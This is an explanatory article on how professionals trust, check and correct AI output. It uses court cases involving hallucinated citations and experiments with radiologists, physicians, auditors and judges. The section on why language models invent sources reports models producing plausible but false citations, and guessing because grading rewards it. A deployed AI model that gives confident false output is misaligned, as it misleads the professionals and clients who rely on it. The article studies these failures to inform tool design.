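# Designing AI tools for professional work: how lawyers, clinicians and accountants trust, check and correct AI output

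## What it means to rely on AI output appropriately

Lawyers, doctors and accountants use AI tools to search records, draft documents and suggest decisions, while a person remains answerable for the result. How a tool presents its output, and the work steps around it, affect whether that person accepts the output, checks it against evidence or corrects it. The goal, which researchers in human-computer interaction call *appropriate reliance*, is to accept output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

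A lawyer who uses an AI tool to help write a brief has a professional duty to verify it before she signs. She can check that each cited case exists, that each quotation matches the original, and that the opinion supports her sentence. But she cannot tell from the brief alone whether the tool missed a precedent that binds the court. She also has no figures for how often the tool makes mistakes on this kind of task, so she has to guess where checking would help most. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, uses a similar example and adds that a lawyer's own experience with a tool may mislead her. A lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents has learned little about how well it drafts arguments from a large set of long ones. The tool's performance can also change while the product's name stays the same.

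*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan, made the risk famous. One lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief because his firm's subscription gave poor access to federal precedent, and a colleague signed and filed it without checking the cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, records that the submission included at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them more for defending the cases after they were questioned than for the original mistake.

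### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, and the usual source for the distinction is Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*. Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, while reliance is acting on the tool's output. Saying that the lawyer who did the research in *Mata* trusted ChatGPT too much conflates the two. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See argue that trust guides people most when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. *Trust Us*, a later attempt to reconcile competing definitions, adds a step between trust and reliance, in which a person weighs their trust against the perceived risk and forms an intention. Circumstances then help or hinder them in acting on it.

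A lawyer may think poorly of an AI tool and still file its draft unchecked because the deadline is an hour away. Her colleague may like the tool and still read every case it cites. She would score lower than him on a trust questionnaire, which could suggest that she relies on the tool less, but her brief is the riskier one.

People fail to rely on AI output appropriately when they accept output that is wrong (*overreliance*) or reject or ignore output that is right (*underreliance*). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, quotes a definition of appropriate reliance with two parts: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acting on the difference. A junior associate who doubts a citation but leaves it in because a partner liked the draft shows the first part but not the second.

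Two human tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion, help to explain these failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching or judging for oneself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 that is close to a pure example. A law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and then filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to avoid a system because one considers its advice inferior or feels able to decide without it.

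A professional can overrely on AI output without showing automation bias. A lawyer who reads the cited case carefully but misses that the brief misdescribes it has overrelied, because she accepted wrong output, even though she searched and judged for herself. A warning against automation bias would not help her, but a tool that showed her the relevant passage might.

### Why language models invent sources

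A language model writes by adding likely words to the text so far, and it learns which words are likely from an enormous body of writing. It can easily learn the format of legal citations because they all give party names, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. But the page on which each case begins is a separate fact, and when the model lacks that fact, it still produces something that looks like a citation. As Charlotin told the news agency AFP, no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to check.

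In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false output, instead of declining to answer because of how developers train and grade them. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model that developers tune to score well on such tests will guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, and they doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would achieve much.

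*Retrieval-augmented generation* is another approach to the problem. The system first fetches documents from a collection, such as a library of judgments, and the model then writes its answer from them. The model can now copy a real citation, but it still writes its own description of what the case decided, and that description can be wrong.

HalluHard, an early 2026 benchmark from research institutes in Switzerland and Germany, tests separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. It includes 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions, and was run on a range of models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the results on research questions for Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer overall. Web search, which is closely related to retrieval from a fixed library, cut the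 rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of claims that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most of the remaining errors were the kind that a reader cannot detect by confirming that the source exists.

Newer models probably invent even fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The analysis found that the newest models almost never cited non-existent academic sources. It appeared in a blog post without peer review and concerned academic references, so it is weak evidence about case law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate.

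### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An *error of commission* is a mistake in the output, such as an invented case or a misstated holding. An *error of omission* is something the output should include but doesn't, such as a controlling precedent. A lawyer reviewing a brief has to check for each in a very different way.

Errors of commission at least leave something to check, but the *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to establish whether an output is right, varies considerably. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each common mistake with a remedy. Lawyers can catch cases that do not exist by searching CourtListener, the free case database her organisation runs, and cases that another court has overturned by using a citator, a service that traces how later courts have treated a decision. If a real case does not support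 the point, the only remedy Hicks offers is to read it carefully. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that quicker checks are not enough because such a case passes a citator check and may look relevant on a skim if it concerns a related area of law.

When an AI tool omits something, the output contains no sentence for a reviewer to check. Williams concludes that the only way to find what is missing is to redo the tool's work, so reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty "even in principle". He cites a New York judge who said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they leave out controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

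Williams slightly overstates the problem. An experienced litigator will notice from memory that the leading case is missing, and Hicks identifies a lawyer who knows the client and the case as the safeguard against briefs that drop a client's strong arguments. But Williams is right about everyone else. Reviewers who depend most on the tool, because the field is new to them, are the least likely to notice a gap.

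### Four outcomes of a review

Output can be right or wrong, and a reviewer can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose two reviewers each go through the same 200 outputs from a tool, 180 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right output, accepted | 171 | 163 |
| Right output, rejected (underreliance) | 9 | 17 |
| Wrong output, rejected (caught) | 12 | 4 |
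| Wrong output, accepted (overreliance) | 8 | 16 |
| **Agreement with the tool** | **179** | **179** |
| **Share of right output accepted** | **95%** | **91%** |
| **Catch rate** | **60%** | **20%** |

Both reviewers accept 179 of the tool's outputs and reject 21, so a firm that logged only acceptances and rejections would find them identical. But 12 of A's rejections are of outputs with real errors, compared with only 4 of B's, so B lets through twice as many errors and also rejects more correct outputs. The reviewers differ in their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The catch rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error and be useless. Williams therefore describes appropriate reliance by both how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output.

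Overall accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A makes the right decision on 183 of the 200 outputs (91.5%) and B on 167 (83.5%). Someone who accepted all 200 unread would be right on 180 (90%), well ahead of B and almost level with A, but would pass all 20 errors on to the client or the court. The distortion grows as tools improve. If only 2 of the 200 outputs were wrong, accepting everything would score 99%.

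Agreement scores therefore cannot show whether checking works. Satisfaction scores cannot either, because a reviewer can be happy with a tool whose mistakes she never notices. Organisations still collect both. Williams quotes a New York playbook that directs legal aid providers to track staff satisfaction and the percentage of outputs accepted on first review. He comments that a high acceptance rate may mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The playbook also calls for error rates, which are harder to measure because someone other than the reviewer has to establish which outputs were wrong.

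The table simplifies in two ways that matter in practice. It treats all wrong outputs as equal, although one invented case in a filed brief can do more damage than a dozen clumsy paraphrases. It also treats each output as either accepted or rejected, when a lawyer may keep a paragraph, cut its second citation and rewrite the rest. Lee and See conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree but used the binary version to keep the discussion manageable. Anyone who applies the table to a brief has to choose what counts as one output, and single claims or citations are more workable than whole documents.

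Some experiments also record the person's own decision before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as changing a correct decision after wrong advice, and correct self-reliance as keeping it. When the advice is right and the first decision was wrong, changing the decision counts as correct AI reliance and keeping it as incorrect self-reliance. This method isolates the effect of the advice on the person's judgment. It suits a doctor who reads a scan before seeing the software's assessment better than a lawyer who starts from a finished draft and has no earlier answer to compare.

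### What the count of court cases can show

Nearly every entry in Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings is a wrong AI output that somebody accepted and filed. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers above 800.

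The number of recorded cases has trended down during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, had cited his figures and written that the problem showed "no sign of abating". The later counts are evidence against that, though the last quarter was incomplete and some rulings may reach the list late.

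Charlotin's list includes decisions where a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some where AI use is alleged but unconfirmed. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain, and The Straits Times cautions that a crowd-sourced list cannot be definitive. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered, but the list does not include the number of AI-assisted filings from the same period. It also misses invented cases that lawyers removed before filing and those that neither the court nor the other side noticed, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of invented cases are caught.

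## How professionals respond to right and wrong AI advice

Court records cannot show what share of AI errors professionals catch, so researchers run experiments in which they give professionals some wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Most of these experiments are in medicine. Studies of auditors and judges provide more evidence on underreliance.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

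In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings and deciding what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

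When the AI suggestion was correct, readers chose the right category about 80% of the time. In the 12 cases where it was wrong, the least experienced readers chose the right category only 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced 45.5%.

These figures slightly understate the catch rate, because a reader who rejected the suggestion and then picked a different wrong category still counted as wrong. The lack of an unaided baseline is a bigger limitation, because the 60-point gap for beginners combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If beginners working alone would have scored 60%, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated.

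AI advice can also be wrong because it fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a different study, in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. This is a medical example of an error of omission, and it suggests that reviewers can pay less attention to the place they should check when the tool doesn't flag it.

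### Whether experience protects

Experience only partly helped the mammogram readers, and the benefit was mainly among the most experienced. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had more favourable results. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. The table shows how often readers still rated those scans as completely unremarkable.

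| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable, with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Unlike the mammography study, the aneurysm study measured how readers performed without AI, and it found no effect on the most experienced readers. But each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings. The mammography study's result for its most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, also comes from only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

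Readers may catch more of an AI's errors because they are better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, or because they distrust all of them. The experienced readers in the mammography study seem to have been somewhat better at telling the difference. They were not ignoring the AI, since their accuracy fell by almost 37 points when it was wrong. It is unclear whether the experienced readers in the aneurysm study recognised each false alarm or ignored the AI's marks altogether. If they ignored the marks, they would have gained nothing from the correct ones either.

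Experience in the field reduces overreliance on average, but it does not ensure that professionals will catch wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong output. Yet even the experienced participants in the mammography experiment erred on more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. An organisation that relies on senior review as its main safeguard should measure what its senior reviewers catch.

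### Physicians given wrong answers by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training in AI helps doctors respond to AI advice. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

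NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on two groups of doctors, one with error-free ChatGPT recommendations and one with flawed recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's reasoning. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

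These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. This trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of that loss comes from not getting correct advice rather than from following wrong advice. Still, the trial shows that neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the tool was enough to prevent overreliance. Whether the training reduced it is unknown, because every participant had taken it.

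The age of ChatGPT-4o matters less than usual here because the researchers decided which answers were wrong. A newer trial used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave 72 physicians with AI training six recommendations, three of them flawed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, compares doctors who saw only the recommendations with doctors who also saw accuracy cues, including a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. The cues raised scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations, so the doctors may have caught more errors, accepted more correct advice, or both.

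Mistakes that researchers plant in AI output may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by leaving GPT-4's own mistakes in place. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of several formats.

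When GPT-4 offered a single diagnosis and it was wrong, the radiologists' diagnosis matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. When it offered a ranked list of five and the first was wrong, the figure rose to between 63% and 80%. The format seems to matter a great deal, but GPT-4 also produced a separate answer for each format and made errors on different cases, five of the 20 with the single diagnosis and seven with the top of the list. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, so these percentages overstate how often they followed the advice.

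Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 avoided most of its wrong answers, while those who read mammograms accepted most of the wrong advice they received. No single catch rate therefore applies to all radiologists, or to professionals in general.

### Right advice that professionals do not use

A 2024 trial is the best-known sign of underreliance among doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half had the usual reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

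The scores alone don't prove that doctors reject good advice, although many people read them that way. A doctor who asks a chatbot a narrow question may never see the answer it would have given to the whole case. In the Pakistani trial, doctors received ready-made recommendations, and those given correct ones scored almost 85%. The comparison is loose because the cases, doctors and models all differed, but it fits the idea that part of the problem in 2024 was that some doctors never saw the right advice.

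Other evidence does suggest that people reject advice from algorithms. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the question find algorithm aversion, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. If so, the experience that helps a senior radiologist reject wrong suggestions may also lead her to reject correct ones.

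The main experiment in accounting concerns auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are fair. Some figures in those accounts are management's estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades, and auditors can gather independent evidence and propose adjustments. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate, telling some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those told it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments, especially when management had built its estimate from relatively objective inputs.

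The evidence differed only in its label, so the label explains the difference in how auditors responded. This demonstrates algorithm aversion more cleanly than the 2024 medical trial does. A complex estimate has no known correct answer, so the study demonstrates underreliance only if the evidence deserved the weight that auditors gave it when it came from the specialist. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because an auditor who discounts contrary evidence ends up closer to the figure that management wanted, and investors who rely on the accounts bear much of the cost.

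### Judges and pretrial risk scores

The Public Safety Assessment is a score that American judges use when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what terms. It combines nine factors to estimate the risk that the person will fail to return to court or commit a new offence. It uses ordinary statistics and has little in common with a language model, but unlike most legal AI tools, it has been tested in a randomized trial in a working court.

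*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), summarises the trial, which covered 1,891 cases. When the score was available, decisions followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Showing the score made no significant difference to how often decisions were wrong about reoffending, in either direction.

A 70% agreement rate mostly reflects cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so it can overstate the recommendation's influence. Suppose a judge's own decisions match the recommendation in 60% of cases, and she changes her decision to follow it in a quarter of the remaining 40%. Agreement is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, although the recommendation changed only 10% of her decisions.

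The trial was also narrower than its case count suggests. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that it took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees the score in half of her cases may keep to her usual routine in all of them for consistency, and might respond more strongly if she saw it every time. The null result is therefore good evidence about that arrangement but weaker evidence about a court that uses the score in every case.

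It is harder to tell whether overrides improve outcomes. The trial compared decisions made with and without the score, so it does not show whether the overrides were wise. Researchers also cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They have to estimate it, for instance by comparing similar cases that courts assign at random to stricter and more lenient judges.

Angelova and colleagues used that approach in a study of 62 judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe. Some judges who overrode the algorithm's score did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make good use of details outside the score, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who overrode the score and did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one predicted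 little about misconduct.

Professionals can also correct a tool's errors by overriding it. In a further analysis of the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail and produced more false alarms about reoffending than the judge's own decisions. Because the recommendations were often wrong, it would be a mistake to count every override as underreliance.

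What counts as an improvement also depends on the aim. Stevenson and Doleac studied a Virginia sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher. Judges departed from the advice more leniently for some groups, but tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. The tool's influence also shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research shows no sign of judges overrelying on risk scores. That seems fair for these tools, but it may not apply to tools that produce finished drafts, which are very different from a score placed beside a case file.

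### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in the federal court in Manhattan, shows overreliance on finished text and conduct that went well beyond it. The details come from Judge Katherine Polk Failla's February 2026 opinion.

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the defendants, Affable, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, and several real cases did not contain the words he attributed to them. He later said that he no longer subscribed to a research database and had no time to go to a bar association library that offered free access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial ones. By his account, he found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features. He then ran some arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI,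 and "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him, and found that he had used AI to generate the false citations and then failed to verify them. The case therefore does not prove that AI checkers corrupt good citations. But in both accounts, the brief contained 14 invented cases after the last automated check, and no person had read the authorities before the brief went to court.

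Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the faulty citations two days after the filing. Feldman answered that his tools had not flagged them, and asked MacMull to run a corrected draft for him. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported it himself.

The court ordered Feldman to explain why it should not punish him. His reply contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and quoted a passage that he attributed to that ruling but that came from an article about the case on a law firm's website. The judge warned him again, in writing, that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. Three weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited a non-existent decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The *Himmelstein* case he needed was against a different party,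 and he had cited it correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

At a hearing in August 2025, Feldman said under oath that he had checked every citation in this last brief, but that for *Himmelstein* he had checked only the citation, not the substance. Failla rejected that explanation too. She found that he had acted in bad faith, because he knew or deliberately avoided learning that his method would produce false citations. Even if she had accepted his whole story, she wrote, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read.

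She entered judgment against his client without a trial on the merits. The client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). In October the court also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for the work of uncovering and reporting the errors. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the court had reduced the fees by 10%, largely because he practised alone and had limited means.

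Automation bias may explain the first brief, but it does not explain the third filing well, because that came after a colleague's list and two court orders. A better interface might have shown the lawyer that a citation could not be found, but he had already received that information by email.

### Why both failures occur in one profession

None of this research varied expertise, time pressure, feedback and stakes separately, so comparing the settings can only suggest causes. Time pressure is the most obvious possible cause but the least tested, since no study compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Feldman blamed a lack of time. The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient, and in RSNA's account of the mammography study, readers sped up as they went along.

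Feedback differs more sharply. A judge can find out that a defendant she released has committed a crime, but not that a defendant she jailed would not have committed one. Overriding a score to be strict therefore rarely produces a visible mistake. Feldman, by contrast, received prompt and specific feedback but did not act on it.

In every real setting here, errors mainly harm people other than the professional: defendants and the public, investors, or a client who lost a lawsuit. No patient was at risk in the experiments. Judges often override their tool, while Feldman accepted his tool's output, so harm to others cannot by itself explain whether people wrongly reject advice or wrongly accept it.

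A better explanation for why some professionals underuse AI advice and others defer to it may be whether they already have an answer of their own when it arrives. A judge has the file and a settled way of deciding bail, and an auditor has management's figure, so both can treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and give it too little weight. A lawyer who starts from a generated draft has no prior answer, and disagreeing with the draft means doing the research that the tool was supposed to save. People also weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they defer more when output is harder to verify.

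A tool's recent record also affects how professionals respond to its advice. The mammogram readers saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Raji and Liu describe the reverse pattern, in which clinicians who receive even a few bad warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, start to ignore the warnings. The same doctor could rely too much on a new tool that has been right so far and ignore correct advice from an older one that has been wrong before. In their joint 2024 guidance, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiology's professional bodies name both automation bias and algorithm aversion as risks.

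The same person can both accept wrong advice and reject right advice from the same tool. Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and cannot tell which. If she accepts 70% of them, she accepts 14 wrong ones and rejects 24 right ones. If a warning halves her acceptance rate to 35%, she accepts only 7 wrong ones but rejects 52 right ones. Making her more sceptical or more trusting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, she needs a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones in the time she has.

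## Studying the work and choosing what the AI should do

The task an AI tool does largely determines whether a professional has time to check its output. A lawyer can confirm a contract's expiry date in seconds if the tool gives the page, but to be sure that the contract contains no unusual clauses, she has to read all of it. A designer therefore has to learn what the work consists of before deciding which parts the AI should do.

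### Interviews, observation and prototypes

Designers usually learn about work by interviewing the people who do it, watching them, or showing them a prototype. Interviews are cheap and good for learning why people work as they do, but people tend to describe how the work should go. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers about how they check facts for business deals. The researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may not work the way they described.

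The difference may concern the habits a designer needs to know about. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an opinion piece in a Canadian legal magazine, claims that many litigators cite cases they have not read, because they copy citations from old templates or rely on the summary printed above a judgment. A commenter with more than three decades in practice replied that they had never seen this. Few lawyers would admit the habit to an interviewer, so more interviews probably wouldn't show how common it is.

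Observation can reveal habits that people forget or prefer not to mention. But someone watching a lawyer read can't see what she is looking for, confidentiality keeps observers away from much of the work, and a week's visit will miss rare problems. Observers also can't watch people use a tool that doesn't exist yet.

A prototype gives people something specific to react to. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, showed 22 legal professionals three prototypes from research on academic reading and writing, hoping to challenge their existing beliefs about what AI could do. One prototype, CorpusStudio, shows writers how other authors have phrased similar sentences and blocks copying and pasting to discourage plagiarism. Participants pointed out that lawyers who draft contracts normally start from a template and adapt its language, so this safeguard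 would get in their way. The problem might never have come up in an interview, because lawyers take this kind of copying for granted.

The first participant tried the prototypes directly, but the sample texts were computing papers and the searches returned nothing of legal interest. The researchers then replaced hands-on use with a demonstration and a longer discussion. Their study therefore records what experienced lawyers think they would do with such tools, but it doesn't show whether they would work faster or overlook a clause.

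Researchers can also start with the wrong question. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues set out to ask American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, about AI for legal research. They learned in early interviews that research was a fairly small part of the job, so they widened their questions to cover all of it. A company already selling an AI research assistant might have asked only how to improve it.

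### What lawyers would hand over

The three groups wanted help with different work, though all of them wanted to keep the final judgment.

| | Would hand over | Would keep | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional lawyers (Han and colleagues) | First drafts of routine documents, summaries, search terms, overviews of unfamiliar industries | Deciding whether evidence is credible and sufficient | Personal liability for each fact, client confidentiality |
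| Lawyers and others in legal work (Swoopes and colleagues) | Summaries, first drafts, formatting, finding similar clauses | Final wording and review, strategy, client relationships | Professional responsibility, nuance, their own voice |
| Public defenders (Cheong and colleagues) | Transcribing and searching recordings, removing duplicate records | Courtroom advocacy, defence strategy, talking to clients | Too much evidence to review, the value of experience and personal trust |

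Fifteen of the 18 lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed had three and a half years' experience or less, so they know the groundwork well but can say less about what a partner needs before signing. Ten of the lawyers said AI reduced the time and effort of routine drafting. They would not let it decide whether a company's account of itself was true. A shareholder may secretly hold shares for someone else, for example, and 13 of the lawyers said companies may select even their public disclosures to make a good impression. Fourteen worried about uploading confidential material, and some first removed names and trade secrets by hand, which takes up some of the time the tool saves.

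The participants in the prototype study were much more senior, with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. One resisted relying on AI to read judgments because a summary could hide an opening for an argument. Another regarded sharing findings with the other side as a strategic decision, even when the findings were correct. But a few would not rule out any task as long as a person reviewed the result, and one considered using AI an ethical obligation to clients. Swoopes and colleagues therefore did not find one boundary that the whole profession would accept.

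Public defenders had the most specific request. Sixteen of the 17 participants, who included one investigator, were eager to use AI on discovery, the evidence that prosecutors hand over. One described receiving 12 hours of video, about ten of which had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Eight wanted a tool that could find a particular moment, such as an officer reading a suspect his rights. Participants accepted a tool's help partly because nobody had time to watch everything. However, some prosecutors release sensitive evidence only on condition that it stays out of AI systems, so defenders can't always use AI where they most want it.

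These lists mostly describe tools people would like to have. Ten of the 17 people in the public defender study had never used AI professionally, and six were law professors, though most of them still supervised students in defender offices. The lists also reflect what people find tedious as much as what they can check. For example, lawyers in all three groups liked having AI summarise long documents, although omissions from a summary are hard to spot.

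*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a New Jersey office that explored language models for its lawyers' daily work. The office judged the models' failure rates unacceptable, partly because they handled legal nuance poorly. The paper compares generation with retrieval, in which software finds documents and the lawyer reads them. A designer can therefore assign at least two parts of legal research separately, finding documents and reading them. A search tool can still miss a case, but it doesn't give the lawyer an AI-written description to check.

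### Fieldwork in clinics and accounting firms

Clinical fieldwork has gone further than the legal interviews because researchers have watched tools in use. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system checked retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and returned a result within minutes. Nurses had previously waited weeks for a specialist's reading.

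The system graded only high-quality photographs, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 that nurses submitted. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also created queues. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. Testing the model's accuracy on good photographs would not have revealed any of these problems. The designers might have avoided many of them by letting nurses override a rejection.

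Fieldwork can also show who should receive the AI's output. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak and colleagues (2020) describe a tool they helped to build at Duke University Hospital, which estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Specialist nurses watched the list of high-risk patients and could look at a patient's record before telephoning the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment. The hospital chose this arrangement over sending busy doctors another automatic alert. It takes up nursing time, but it gives the first check to someone who has time to do it.

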